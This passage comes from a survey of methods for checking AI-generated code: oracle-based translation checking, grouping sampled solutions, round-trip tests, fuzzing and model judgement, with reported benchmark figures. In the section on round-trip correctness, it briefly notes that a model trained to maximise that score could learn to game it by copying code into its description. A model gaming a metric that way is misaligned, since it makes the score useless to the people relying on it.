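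That result would be hard to maintain, however. Across 14 programs, it was more than ten times as long as the language model's translation, and Rust's standard style checker issued 372 warnings per function. VERT uses it only as an oracle, a program that supplies the right answers. The language model writes a separate, readable translation, and VERT compares it with the oracle. Because both programs are in Rust, one tool can run them side by side.

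VERT first has to find where the oracle keeps its inputs, which is not obvious in code that resembles assembly. In the 2024 version, the user supplies one sample call, such as reversing the digits of 123, with 321 as the expected result. VERT replaces these numbers with 456 and 654, repeats the conversion and looks for the places that changed. It then puts variables there so that it can run the oracle on any input.

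The comparison itself has up to three stages, each with a limit of 120 seconds:

1. Property-based testing runs both programs on random inputs and checks that neither crashes and that their outputs are equal.
2. Bounded model checking uses Kani, a model checker for Rust that replaces the random inputs with symbolic ones. Kani follows each loop for at most a fixed number of iterations and then looks for any input within that bound that leads to a crash or a difference.
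3. Full verification raises the bound until Kani can also show that no loop ever runs longer.

A translation that reaches the time limit in the second or third stage fails. After a failure, VERT adds the counterexamples it has found to the prompt and asks the model for a new translation, up to 20 times.

Yang and colleagues tested several models, of which Anthropic's Claude 2, from 2023, did best. For the 520 C programs, most of them solutions to programming contests, the results were:

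| How Claude 2 produced the translation | Compiled | Passed random testing | Passed bounded checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 239 | 49 | 6 |
| Repeated attempts, with repair of compiler errors | 339 | 195 | 29 |
| The same, with counterexamples in the prompt | 339 | 209 | 193 |

The counterexamples hardly changed the number of translations that passed random testing, but they raised the number that passed the bounded check from 29 to 193. This is probably because the model checker finds boundary cases that random inputs almost never hit, like n = 100 in the earlier example, and the language model can often fix such a case once it is in the prompt. A special case for that one input would not be enough, because VERT rechecks the new translation on all inputs within the bound. Programs in C++ and Go showed the same pattern. Across all three languages, about 40% of the translations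 passed the bounded check, compared with 1% for Claude 2 on its own.

Only 15 of the 193 C translations also passed full verification. Yang and colleagues left that stage out of the version they published in 2025, where they claim equivalence up to a bound. Programs with pointers were much harder than contest solutions. Of 14 such programs, 7 passed random testing. Two of those 7 passed the bounded check, which timed out on the other 5.

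False alarms do more harm in VERT than in human review, because a reviewer can dismiss them, but VERT puts a false counterexample into the prompt as an instruction to change a correct program. The 120 false alarms in Kim and colleagues' test of VERT suggest that this could happen fairly often unless somebody states the input domain. Yang and colleagues do let the user add assumptions, including one that restricts strings to plain ASCII characters, because Rust strings may contain other characters that would crash an oracle derived from C.

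VERT's false alarms over undefined behaviour seem to come from its oracle, because the WebAssembly compiler has to choose one behaviour and VERT then accepts only that one as correct.

The oracle also enlarges the trusted base. In the 2025 version, Yang and colleagues say it includes the C compiler for WebAssembly, rWasm, the Rust compiler, Kani and its engine, along with everything these tools depend on. They acknowledge that this is a lot compared with a traditional proof assistant, but argue that it is still more trustworthy and easier to check than the language model. That seems right, since these are fixed programs that many people use and test. But an error in the WebAssembly route would change the reference, and VERT would then prompt the model to reproduce the error.

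### Choosing among samples when there is no reference

All of these systems need a trusted program to start from, and someone who asks a model to solve a new problem usually has none. Cho and colleagues ask the model for several solutions and group those that behave the same, a method they call Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning. The largest group is a reasonable guess at the correct one, because programs that always give the right answer must behave alike, while wrong programs can go wrong in many ways.

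The first solution starts a group and becomes its representative. The method compares each later solution with the representatives of the existing groups, beginning with the largest group. It makes each comparison with CrossHair, a symbolic executor that runs Python functions and uses Z3. If CrossHair finds a counterexample, the method moves on to the next group. If it finds none in the time allowed, the solution joins the group. A solution that differs from every representative starts a new group.

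In the problem with lists of 1 to 13 integers, the first two solutions behave differently on the list [0, 0, −1], so they go into separate groups. The third and fourth solutions each start another group, and the remaining six join the first group. The method returns the representative of that group, whose seven members are all correct. It needs 12 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 45.

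The shortcut assumes that two programs that both match the representative also match each other. This is always true of real equivalence, but it can fail when "match" only means that CrossHair found no difference before the time ran out. The grouping can then depend on the order of the solutions.

### Shared mistakes and the filter against them

The largest group can be wrong. Suppose a problem asks for a function that returns 0 for numbers below 100 and n // 10 for all others, and that four of ten solutions are correct. If the six wrong solutions contain six different errors, the four correct ones form the largest group and the method picks a correct solution. If all six make the same error of returning 0 for n = 100, they form the largest group and the method picks a wrong solution.

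The solver's result is correct in the second case, because the six programs are equivalent. But equivalent programs can all be wrong. Samples from the same model are also not independent. If a problem's wording leads the model to misread it once, it may well do so in most of the samples, and drawing more of them does not help.

Cho and colleagues therefore filter the solutions before grouping them. Programming problems often come with a few example inputs and their correct outputs, and the method discards solutions that fail on these. The problem's author writes the examples, so they are not affected by the model's misreading. In the case above, an example with n = 100 would remove all six wrong solutions, but one with n = 50 would remove none.

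### How much the method gains

Cho and colleagues tested the method on seven openly available models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, all small by current standards. They used HumanEval+, a set of 164 Python problems with extensive hidden tests, and 438 contest problems from a newer benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Each model wrote ten solutions per problem, and the score was the share of problems for which the chosen solution passed the hidden tests.

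They compared it with several other ways of choosing. One groups solutions by the similarity of their text, using a score named CodeBLEU. In another, the model itself picks the solution that it judges best. Two published methods, CodeT and SRank, have the model write test cases and group the solutions by their results on those tests. The averages over the seven models are:

| Way of choosing among ten solutions | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
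|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.754 | 0.565 |
| The model's own choice | 0.761 | 0.569 |
| Similar text (CodeBLEU) | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| CodeT | 0.793 | 0.611 |
| SRank | 0.798 | 0.613 |
| Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning | 0.826 | 0.647 |
| Perfect choice | 0.873 | 0.704 |

Even a perfect chooser would fail on problems where none of the ten solutions is correct, so the last row shows the highest possible score. On both benchmarks, the symbolic method closes about 60% of the gap between choosing at random and that maximum. Cho and colleagues emphasise that it needs no model-written tests, trained verifier or further calls to the model. Across seven models, two benchmarks and 5, 10 or 20 solutions per problem, the symbolic method was best or tied for best in 40 of the 42 combinations. Both exceptions were on LiveCodeBench. In one, gpt-oss-20b, among the strongest of the seven models, scored 0.881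 with the symbolic method and 0.885 with SRank.

Much of the lead over CodeT and SRank seems to come from the filter. When Cho and colleagues removed it, the average fell by 4.4 points on HumanEval+ and 4.0 points on LiveCodeBench, to about 0.78 and 0.61. Those scores are still higher than a random choice's but slightly below those of CodeT and SRank, which, according to Cho and colleagues, do not use the public examples. The fairest comparison would give all the methods the same filter. Testing a random choice among the solutions that pass the filter would also help isolate what the symbolic comparison adds.

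In the same experiment, Cho and colleagues measured how common shared mistakes are by counting the problems on which the largest group contained more wrong solutions than correct ones, although at least two of the ten solutions were correct. Summed over the seven models, there were 64 such cases on HumanEval+ and 151 on LiveCodeBench without the filter, and 35 and 78 with it. On LiveCodeBench, the filter reduced the number for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 16 to none, and the model's score rose from 0.178 to 0.256. For gpt-oss-20b the number fell only from 29 to 19. The wrong solutions in those 19 cases had mostly passed the public examples, so neither the examples nor the agreement among the solutions revealed the mistakes.

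## Checking code by a round trip

Comparing samples from one model cannot expose a mistake that most of them share. A round trip can check some pairs of functions without a second solution or a reference implementation. For example, if one function compresses a file and another restores it, running both in turn should return the original file.

People who rely on round trips do so mainly because they are cheap. To test a compressor directly, somebody has to supply the correct compressed output for each input. A round trip needs only inputs, which a computer can generate by the million, and the whole specification is that the second function undoes the first. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, take the idea from property-based testing, in which a programmer states a property that should hold for every input and a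 tool tries it on many generated ones. Here the property is:

```
decode(encode(x)) = x
```

A round-trip test can catch mistakes in run-length encoding, a simple form of compression. The encoder replaces each run of equal letters with the letter and a count, so "aab" becomes (a, 2), (b, 1). An easy mistake is to store a run only when the next letter differs, which loses the last run. The faulty encoder turns "aab" into (a, 2), and the decoder returns "aa". The test fails on this and every other non-empty input, without anyone having to work out the expected output.

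### A pair that agrees and is still wrong

Suppose the reference is a simple cipher that shifts each capital letter three places along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. A model writes its own encoder and decoder, but shifts by four:

```python
def shift(text, k):
    return "".join(chr((ord(c) - 65 + k) % 26 + 65) for c in text)

def reference_encode(text): return shift(text, 3)
def reference_decode(text): return shift(text, -3)

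def generated_encode(text): return shift(text, 4)
def generated_decode(text): return shift(text, -4)
```

The reference encoder turns HAL into KDO. The generated encoder turns HAL into LEP, and the generated decoder turns LEP back into HAL. The generated pair passes this round-trip test on every string of capital letters, so more round-trip tests will not reveal the error. Symbolic execution of the round trip would not reveal it either, since it could only confirm that the pair passes on all strings up to some length. The error appears when the generated code exchanges messages with the reference, because the generated decoder turns KDO into GZK instead of HAL.

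A passing round trip shows that the encoder loses no information and that the decoder reverses it. Many wrong pairs also pass. All 26 shifts pass, including the shift by zero, which returns the text unchanged, and so do all of the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ ciphers that substitute letters one for one. A model that writes both functions in one answer is also likely to repeat a misread number in both, and the test cannot detect that mistake.

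### Pairing the generated encoder with the reference decoder

The test is much stronger if one half of the pair is trusted. The generated encoder turns HAL into LEP, but the reference decoder shifts LEP back by three and returns IBM, so the encoder fails on the first input.

When this test succeeds on every input, it can prove full equivalence. Let e be the reference encoder, d the reference decoder and g the generated encoder, and suppose that for every x in the domain D:

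```
d(e(x)) = x      the reference pair works
d(g(x)) = x      the generated encoder passes the test
```

Then d(g(x)) = d(e(x)) for every x in D. Suppose also that d is one-to-one on the combined outputs of both encoders, so that it never decodes two different codes among them to the same text. Then g(x) = e(x) for every x in D, and the two encoders are functionally equivalent. The argument applies to each input separately, so passing the test on a thousand inputs establishes equality on those thousand.

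The one-to-one condition has to cover the outputs of both encoders together. It always holds on the outputs of e alone, because if e(x) and e(y) decode to the same text, then x = y. The same is true of g. The condition can fail only if a code from one encoder decodes to the same text as a different code from the other, and then the encoders disagree on that text. So once the test has succeeded everywhere, the condition holds exactly when the encoders are equal. The tester therefore has to know from the format itself that each text has only one code, which is obvious for the shift cipher.

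A generated run-length encoder can pass the round trip without matching the reference. The reference encodes "aaa" as one run, (a, 3). A generated encoder might produce (a, 2), (a, 1), and the reference decoder returns "aaa" for both. An encoder that stored every letter as its own run would also pass on every input, though it would compress nothing.

Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the reference is supposed to specify. If the decoder only has to recover the text, both codes are acceptable, and the round trip through the reference decoder is the right test. It then checks a kind of refinement, since the format allows several codes for the same text. If another program compares the stored codes or computes checksums from them, the encoders have to match exactly, and the round trip misses a real difference.

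Decompiling a program and compiling it again is also a round trip, with the decompiler as the generated encoder and the compiler as the trusted decoder. A successful round trip shows that the reconstructed source, built with that compiler and those settings, gives the same program. The reconstructed source may still differ from the programmer's original, because many different C programs compile to the same machine code. The guarantee also may not hold with a different compiler, as the division-by-zero case in DeCompCert showed.

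### Inputs that the encoder never produces

Testing a generated decoder against the reference encoder leaves a different gap. If the generated decoder returns x for e(x) on every x in D, it agrees with the reference decoder on everything the reference encoder can produce. The test never feeds it anything else. Take this run-length decoder:

```python
def generated_decode(runs):
    return "".join(letter * count for letter, count in runs)
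```

Suppose the reference decoder raises an error if a count is below 1, but the generated decoder has no such check. Given (a, −2), the generated decoder returns an empty string, because that is the result in Python of repeating a letter a negative number of times. It still passes every round trip, because no encoder writes a negative count.

The error RustAssure found in the translated UTF-8 library is of this type. The C and Rust functions gave different results for the bytes C2 41, which do not form a valid character. A round trip that encoded every Unicode character and decoded it again would never produce that sequence. Malformed input matters because decoders often read untrusted files and messages. To check how the decoders handle it, a tester has to give both of them arbitrary or deliberately damaged input and compare the results.

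### Asking the model for the inverse

Without a reference, the remaining option is to have a model write both directions. The shift example shows why a match then proves little by itself. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (Dai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a match can still be strong evidence if the model solves the two problems separately and they need different algorithms. For example, writing a parser is quite unlike writing the printer for the same format, so a model is less likely to make matching mistakes in both.

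The method uses the model to restate the original problem as its inverse, then samples solutions to each version independently. The simplest check accepts a program p and an inverse q if q(p(x)) = x for every x and q never returns the same result for two different inputs. The second condition is the one-to-one requirement again, applied to a generated function. Without it, the same inverse could pass the check with many different programs, as the run-length decoder does with both encoders.

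The shift by four would still pass, but the argument is that such cases should be rare. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 30% of the time, makes error A 50% of the time and makes error B 20% of the time. If two of its solutions behave alike, the chance that they are correct is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²), or about 24%. Now suppose the model also solves the inverse problem correctly 30% of the time, but makes the counterpart of A only 20% of the time and the counterpart of B 50% of the time. If a solution and an inverse match, the chance that they are correct is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 31%. If the model never made either counterpart error, a match would guarantee correctness.

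Dai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about how models err, some suitable change of problem can produce a gain of this kind. They do not prove that inversion is such a change, and they say that they chose it by intuition and then tested it.

Many functions have no inverse. Squaring, for example, maps both 2 and −2 to 4, so the output doesn't determine the input. For such functions, Dai and colleagues ask for an inverse that returns the set of all possible inputs, here {2, −2}. The check requires that the set contain the original input, that every member of the set produce the same output, and that the sets for different outputs not overlap. If a function has several arguments, the method usually inverts it with respect to only one. For example, listing every graph in which two nodes are five steps apart is infeasible, but a program can list the pairs of nodes at that distance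 in a given graph.

Problems with several correct answers need another step. One task gives a string with some letters replaced by "?" and asks for replacements so that the letters of a target string appear in order. For "??" and the target "a", both "aa" and "ab" are correct. GPT-4o solved this task in 7% of its samples, while its most common wrong behaviour made up 23%, so choosing the largest group of solutions that behave alike would fail. Dai and colleagues have the model write one program that lists every valid filling and another that lists every target for which a given filling is valid. If the two lists agree, the method accepts any ordinary solution whose answer appears in the first list. The method found the correct program for this task.

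Dai and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. On average over the three models, a program that matched an inverse was 16 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that passed the best competing check. The competing checks included agreement with another solution to the same problem, model-written tests, and model-written conditions that the output must satisfy. When they removed the one-to-one conditions and their counterparts, the probability that a matching program was correct fell by 23% on average. This is good evidence that the conditions make the check more reliable and that undoing an operation is not enough.

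Dai and colleagues checked the proofs by computer, but the proofs cover the design of the conditions, not the generated programs. The method checks the programs by trying the conditions on about two dozen inputs per problem. The model also writes these inputs.

Their analysis found that the method selected a wrong program in 34% of the failures. In half of these cases, the two directions were not independent and shared an error, often because the model had solved the inverse problem by calling a forward solution inside it. Most of the others came from weak test inputs. In the remaining 66% of failures, a correct program existed but the method found no match, usually because the inverse problem was too hard for the model. The method took about 2.5 times as long and used 4.9 times as many tokens as choosing the largest group of solutions.

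### From code to a description and back

A round trip can also start from code instead of data. The model receives trusted code, describes it in English, and then writes new code from the description. If the new code behaves like the original, the description must have kept enough of what the code does.

Allamanis and colleagues turned this into a score for language models, which they call round-trip correctness, or RTC. Let x be the original code, M the step that produces a description y, and M⁻¹ the step that produces new code x̂ from the description:

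```
RTC(x) = E over y from M(x) [ E over x̂ from M⁻¹(y) [ sim(x̂, x) ] ]
```

E stands for the average over everything the model might produce, and sim measures how closely the new code matches the old. For ordinary code writing, sim is 1 if the existing unit tests pass with the new code in place and 0 otherwise. Averaging over all possible outputs is impossible, so E is estimated by drawing three descriptions, generating one piece of code from each, and averaging the three results.

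One of their examples is a function that skips items it has seen recently. It keeps a window of the last n items, and the code being described updates a count when the window is full. Of Gemini Pro's three descriptions, one left out the condition that the window must be full and another was wrong. The code generated from the remaining description passed the tests, so the score is 1/3. That code explicitly removes the oldest item from the window, whereas the original only reads that item, and the window drops it automatically. Both give the same result, but a text comparison would have penalised the difference.

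A model may be able to work out the missing code from the surrounding code alone, for example when the function is named `is_palindrome`. Allamanis and colleagues therefore measure the lift, which is the RTC score minus the score the model gets when the description is only "TODO: Implement." They tested seven models from 2023 and early 2024 on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They compared RTC with the usual score, pass@1, which is the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt from the human-written description.

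| Model | Score with no description | RTC | Lift (percentage points) | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 9.8% | 40.2% | 30.4 | 75.6% |
| Gemini v1 Pro | 15.2% | 34.8% | 19.6 | 63.4% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 11.0% | 31.7% | 20.7 | 46.3% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 15.2% | 18.9% | 3.7 | 33.4% |
| PaLM 2-S* | 8.5% | 18.3% | 9.8 | 37.6% |
| PaLM 2-S+ | 7.3% | 10.6% | 3.3 | 29.3% |
| PaLM 2-S | 8.5% | 8.3% | −0.2 | 19.5% |

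Gemini Nano 2 reaches 18.9%, but its lift is small because it would get 15.2% with no description. Its descriptions therefore contributed little. DeepSeekCoder would get only 9.8% without descriptions.

RTC and pass@1 have a correlation of 0.96 across the seven models, and the same correlation on ARCADE, a benchmark of data-science tasks. The three versions of PaLM 2 follow the same trend despite having the same number of parameters, so model size alone does not explain the result. RTC is therefore a good way to rank models when no human-written descriptions exist. A check on generated code, however, has to judge a single answer. The correlation is much weaker evidence that RTC can do this, because a metric can rank models well and still misjudge individual answers.

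Because the test needs no human descriptions, it can use real software. Allamanis and colleagues collected 77 open-source Python projects with working tests and took random stretches of 32 to 384 characters from them. They discarded the roughly 40% of stretches whose deletion did not change the test results, because the tests could not have judged a replacement either. They kept the 58 projects that still had enough samples, 5,961 in total. Scores varied widely between projects, which HumanEval and ARCADE cannot show. Both Gemini models did well on a collection of textbook algorithms but badly on jedi, a library that analyses Python code.

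### How a description trip can mislead

Allamanis and colleagues point out that the score is only as good as the similarity test, and their experiment with edits shows how much this matters. The model describes a change to a piece of code and then has to make the change from its description. Gemini Pro scores 12.9% and Gemini Nano 2 scores 5.2% if sim requires the exact original text, but they score 73.7% and 72.3% if sim is BLEU. Most of the text stays the same in an edit, so a model that changed nothing would do well on BLEU, and the gap between the two models almost disappears.

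The formula does not require unit tests or text scores, however. Its last step compares generated code with a trusted original, as in the earlier sections, so a symbolic checker such as UC-KLEE could replace sim. A match would then be much stronger evidence that the two programs behave the same way.

Another objection is that a model could cheat by returning the code itself instead of a description, which the second step could then copy back for a perfect score. Allamanis and colleagues think this is unlikely with ordinary training, but warn that it could arise naturally if somebody trained a model to maximise the score. They limit descriptions to 128 characters, mainly so that wordy models gain no advantage, and this also prevents models from copying longer stretches of code in full.

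The score also combines two skills, describing code and writing code from a description. A trip can fail because the description was poor or because the model wrote bad code from a good description. For anyone checking a particular program, the second kind of failure wrongly counts against the description.

A round trip that starts from the model's own code can succeed even when that code is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Min et al., 2023) introduced IdentityChain, in which the model writes code from a human-written description, describes that code, and writes code again from its own description. The two programs are then compared. *InverseCoder* (2024) measures consistency in the same way, treating the first program as the correct answer. In both methods the model writes the first program, which could be the faulty function from the earlier example that returns 0 for n = 100. The model may accurately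 describe this function as returning 0 for numbers up to 100 and then reproduce it exactly, so the round trip succeeds although the program is wrong. This is consistent with Min and colleagues' argument that consistency is a separate quality from accuracy, and it means that a perfect consistency score isn't evidence that the code is correct.

*EVALOOOP* (Fang, Ding et al., 2025) closes this gap by running tests on the code after every round trip. It repeats the cycle of code and description up to ten times and stops at the first failure. Across 96 models tested on MBPP Plus, a set of Python problems with many added tests, the share of problems solved fell by 2.65 to 47.62 percentage points within ten cycles.

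In one case reported by Fang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini first wrote a correct function that checks whether a list consists of consecutive integers with no repeats. By the fifth cycle, its description asked only for an unbroken sequence from the smallest number to the largest, and the new function accepted [1, 2, 2, 3]. The later description does not mention repeats, so the condition seems to have been lost in the English before it was lost in the code, although Fang and colleagues consider the two descriptions equivalent.

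### Grading the description instead of the model

A round trip through a description can also test the description itself. In *SONAR*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) give a separate model a summary of a Python function, along with the function's signature, and ask it for an implementation. They then run the original and new functions on automatically generated inputs and score the summary's correctness as the share of inputs on which the outputs agree. The same model writes the code for every summary, so differences between scores reflect the summaries.

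To test the score, two of the researchers compared pairs of summaries and marked the more correct one in each. On the 84 pairs where they agreed, SONAR gave that summary the higher score 96% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored the summaries by reading them next to the code, did so 60% and 51% of the time. SONAR used an older and weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write the code, so its advantage probably comes from running the code. Counting only the pairs where the researchers agreed helps every method, but it cannot explain the gap between them.

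SONAR also partly addresses the copying problem. A summary that repeated the source line by line would score close to 1 for correctness, because any competent model could rebuild the function from it. Dristi and Dwyer therefore score abstraction separately, by having three models write three implementations each from the summary and measuring how much the nine differ. A summary that spells out every step scores low because the implementations differ little. In their comparison of 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote some of the most correct summaries, but it often listed the steps of the code one by one.

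### Translating code and translating it back

The same method applies to translation between programming languages. A model translates a Python function into Rust and then back into Python. The two Python versions run in the same environment, so a checker avoids the differences in data layout that complicated the C and Rust comparisons in RustAssure and VERT.

The comparison runs the original Python and the final Python but never the Rust version, which is the program somebody wants to use. Errors in the two translations can cancel out. Suppose the original has a comment that numbers under 100 give 0. The Rust translation keeps the comment but tests for n ≤ 100 by mistake. On the way back, the model follows the comment and writes n ≤ 99. The final Python matches the original on every input, but the Rust function is wrong for n = 100. The check can also raise a false alarm when the model translates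 a correct Rust function into faulty Python.

Both problems go away if the way back is a fixed, trusted tool, as when a compiler recompiles a decompiler's output. Few pairs of languages have such a tool that produces comparable code. The other remedy is to test the intermediate program. Fang and colleagues had 16 models translate programs from Python through PHP, Ruby, JavaScript and Perl and back to Python, and ran each version against tests in its own language. Over the chain, the share of correct programs fell by between 32% and 54% from its starting level. However, tests of the intermediate program already provide evidence about the translation, so the trip back adds little.

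### Predicting the result instead of running the code

Some round-trip research tests models rather than programs. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) introduces RoundTripCodeEval, a benchmark built from four compression methods: run-length encoding, Huffman coding, arithmetic coding and LZW, which builds a dictionary of repeated strings. For each of 250 inputs, the model is given the code of an encoder or a decoder and must work out the result without running any code.

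The model has four tasks. Given the encoder, it has to predict the compressed form of an input and recover an input from its compressed form. Given the decoder, it has to do the same two things. Two of the tasks therefore follow the code forwards, and two require the model to reverse it. An answer counts only if it matches the correct value, with a small tolerance for decimal numbers.

Maveli and colleagues tested 15 openly available models with 1 to 33 billion parameters. The best, QwQ-32B, did reasonably well on run-length encoding, where at least one of its five attempts was right for 53% to 67% of the inputs, depending on the task. When the models saw a Huffman encoder and had to predict its output, all 15 scored zero. Huffman coding requires counting every character, building a tree from the counts and writing out codes of different lengths, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. Letting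 models criticise and revise their answers helped in the first round but hardly at all after that. Training QwQ-32B on about 90 worked examples per compression method raised its scores for the other three methods but left Huffman encoding at zero.

Maveli and colleagues conclude that current models lack the internal coherence to reason reliably about code in both directions. The models they tested are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the result may not hold for today's strongest ones. It also doesn't show whether a generated program is correct. The benchmark gives the model a working encoder, which a Python interpreter could run to get the right answer in a fraction of a second. A model may be unable to carry out Huffman coding step by step and still write a correct Huffman encoder, just as a programmer can write a sorting function without being able to sort a million numbers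 by hand. The scores are relevant to a checker only if the checker uses a model to predict what a program will do instead of running the program.

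## Sampled inputs and model judgement as cheaper checks

If both programs can run, differential testing can compare them by running the reference and the generated program on the same concrete inputs and checking whether the results match. The inputs often come from a fuzzer, a tool that generates thousands of them. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, and when an input reaches new code, they generate variations of it.

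The main argument for differential testing is that it runs the code with the real operating system, libraries and compiler instead of substitute models like KLEE's. It therefore also detects faults that a library or the compiler introduces. It works in any language, and it can compare programs in two languages if someone converts the inputs and outputs. Every mismatch comes with an input that anyone can use to rerun both programs and confirm the difference, though people may still disagree about whether that input belongs to the domain.

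Good inputs can take a lot of work to produce. A program that reads structured data such as XML rejects most random strings immediately, so somebody has to write a generator that produces valid ones. Coding agents can now write these generators. In *Fuzzing with Agents?*, Vikram (2026) had an agent write input generators for seven Java libraries. For four of the libraries, the agent's generators reached significantly more of the code's branches than generators written by people.

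### What a run of passing tests shows

One mismatch disproves equivalence. Agreement on many inputs is weaker evidence, and a short calculation gives its strength. Let p be the disagreement rate, the probability that the two programs differ on an input drawn from the tester's distribution. If the tester draws n inputs independently, the probability that the programs agree on all of them is:

```
(1 − p)^n  ≤  e^(−pn)
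```

If the disagreement rate p were 3/n or more, the probability of n agreements in a row would be at most e⁻³, or about 5%. After n agreements, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/n. For example, 3,000 passing tests give a bound of 0.1%, and 30,000 give 0.01%.

The bound is useful if the tester draws inputs the way real users would supply them. If the mismatch rate is below 0.1%, a service that calls the function a million times a day would average fewer than 1,000 mismatches a day. That might be acceptable for ranking search results but not for processing payments.

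The bound gives no assurance about inputs that the distribution rarely produces. For the two earlier functions that differ only at n = 100, the disagreement rate on uniformly random 32-bit integers is about 1 in 4.3 billion, so 3,000 tests will almost certainly all pass. Lowering the bound to that rate would take about 13 billion tests, three times the number needed to try every input once. But if the tester draws from the integers 0 to 200, the chance that 3,000 tests all miss n = 100 is only about 1 in 3 million. The choice of distribution matters far more here than the number of tests, and a tester who has not read the code may not know which range to choose.

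The calculation also assumes that the inputs are independent of each other and of the program. A fuzzer that builds new inputs from earlier ones breaks this assumption, so the bound does not apply to it, even though it may find differences sooner. The assumption fails too if a model repairs its code using the failing inputs and the tester then reruns the same inputs, which can be avoided by testing the repaired code on a new set.

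For some kinds of function, a small number of tests is reliable. In *OEIS-Equiv*, Lin and Chen (2026) paired programs that compute the same integer sequence, one found by automated search and the other written by the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They kept pairs that agreed on 207 inputs: every integer from 0 to 200 and six larger ones, up to 5,001. They then drew 200 of these pairs at random and constructed a computer-checked proof of equivalence for each. The programs are short and made of arithmetic, conditions and loops, and few such programs would have a special case that first appears above 5,001. A small number of tests is probably less reliable for business software, because of its thresholds and exceptions.

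### How often AI refactorings change behaviour

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), who built SONAR, used fuzzing in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* to measure how often models break code when refactoring it. They took 364 Python problems with reference solutions from HumanEval and MBPP, which contain single functions, and APPS, which contains whole programs. They asked six models to make each solution faster and, separately, to simplify it. They told the models to return the code unchanged if they could not change it safely.

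This produced 4,368 refactorings. After removing those that timed out or did not compile, Dristi and Dwyer compared the remaining 3,538 with the originals on 2,000 fuzzed inputs per function or 1,000 per program. GPT-4 proposed the limits on valid inputs, and people checked them. If any output differed, the refactoring was counted as having changed the code's behavior.

| Dataset | Refactorings compared | Changed behaviour | Changed but passed the existing tests | Existing tests per problem |
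|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,507 | 333 (22%) | 69 | 7.7 |
| MBPP | 766 | 194 (25%) | 42 | 3.0 |
| APPS | 1,265 | 406 (32%) | 91 | 21.2 |

GPT-4o changed the code's behaviour in 19% of its refactorings, Olmo-3 and Qwen-2.5-Coder in 22%, CodeLlama in 26%, StarChat2 in 34% and Codestral in 35%. Simplifying code was about as risky as speeding it up, although it usually needs smaller edits.

The existing test suites missed 202 of the 933 changed refactorings, or about 22%. APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP but missed a similar share. Dristi and Dwyer suggest that the extra tests may repeatedly check the same paths through the code.

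The overall share of refactorings that changed a program's behaviour, 26%, is probably an underestimate. Some of the refactorings that passed may differ on inputs the fuzzer never tried, and the 830 that Dristi and Dwyer removed include programs that failed outright. Code that a model returned unchanged also counts as equivalent, so the rate among real edits may be higher. The 26% could instead be too high if the limits on valid inputs were too loose for some problems.

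Because unchanged code passes every equivalence test, a checker also needs to confirm that the requested change was made. The survey *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) reports results from SWE Refactor Bench, in which coding agents made 520 attempts to migrate code. In 252 attempts, the agent completed the migration but broke behavioural tests. In another 30, the code passed the tests but the agent had not done the migration properly.

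Five of Dristi and Dwyer's six models date from 2024 or earlier, and the sixth, Olmo-3, is from late 2025. *FrontierRefactor* (2026) tests newer agents, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 60 tasks that involve refactoring a codebase to run faster. Those tasks are very different, so the results cannot show how far the rate has fallen on short functions.

### Asking a model when the code cannot run

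Differential testing needs both programs to run. This can be impossible if a program depends on an obsolete system or a licensed library, or unsafe if it could cause damage. *Functionally Equivalent or Not?* (Kachroo, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gives these as reasons to have a language model read the code instead. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) adds that training a coding model on real projects means building a separate environment for each project and running its tests repeatedly, and that a model that could predict the results would save this work.

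A model can also detect a changed boundary by reading the code, whereas sampling has to hit it by chance. But the model's judgement has no guarantee like the 3/n bound. Researchers can only measure how often a model is right on pairs whose correct answer they already know.

*EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,400 such pairs in six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs. An earlier version with the same title (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for each category. OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the 17 models tested in that version, with 78.0% of its verdicts correct overall, where guessing would give 50%.

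| Programs | What separates an equivalent pair | Accuracy of o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| C | A compiler has deleted code that can never run | 68.8% |
| CUDA, for graphics processors | A compiler has reorganised the loops and memory use | 59.0% |
| x86-64 assembly | A search program has found faster instructions | 84.5% |
| Python | Two people solved the same contest problem | 84.2% |
| Python | Variable names | 88.2% |
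| Python | Different solutions and variable names | 83.2% |

The prompt defines equivalence separately for each category. For the CUDA pairs, for example, rounding errors don't count as differences. The final version of the paper covers 19 models, and the best accuracies in the two hardest categories are 63.8% and 76.2%.

Most of o3-mini's errors on CUDA were false alarms. It recognised 90.5% of the inequivalent pairs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. The inequivalent pairs came from different programs, so a model could identify most of them without careful reasoning. Li and colleagues also made a subtler change to a matrix multiplication that o3-mini had correctly judged equivalent to its reference. They deleted a command that makes parallel threads wait for each other, so threads could read data before other threads had written it. o3-mini still called the programs equivalent until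 it was given a hint about the missing synchronisation.

### Small edits and long programs

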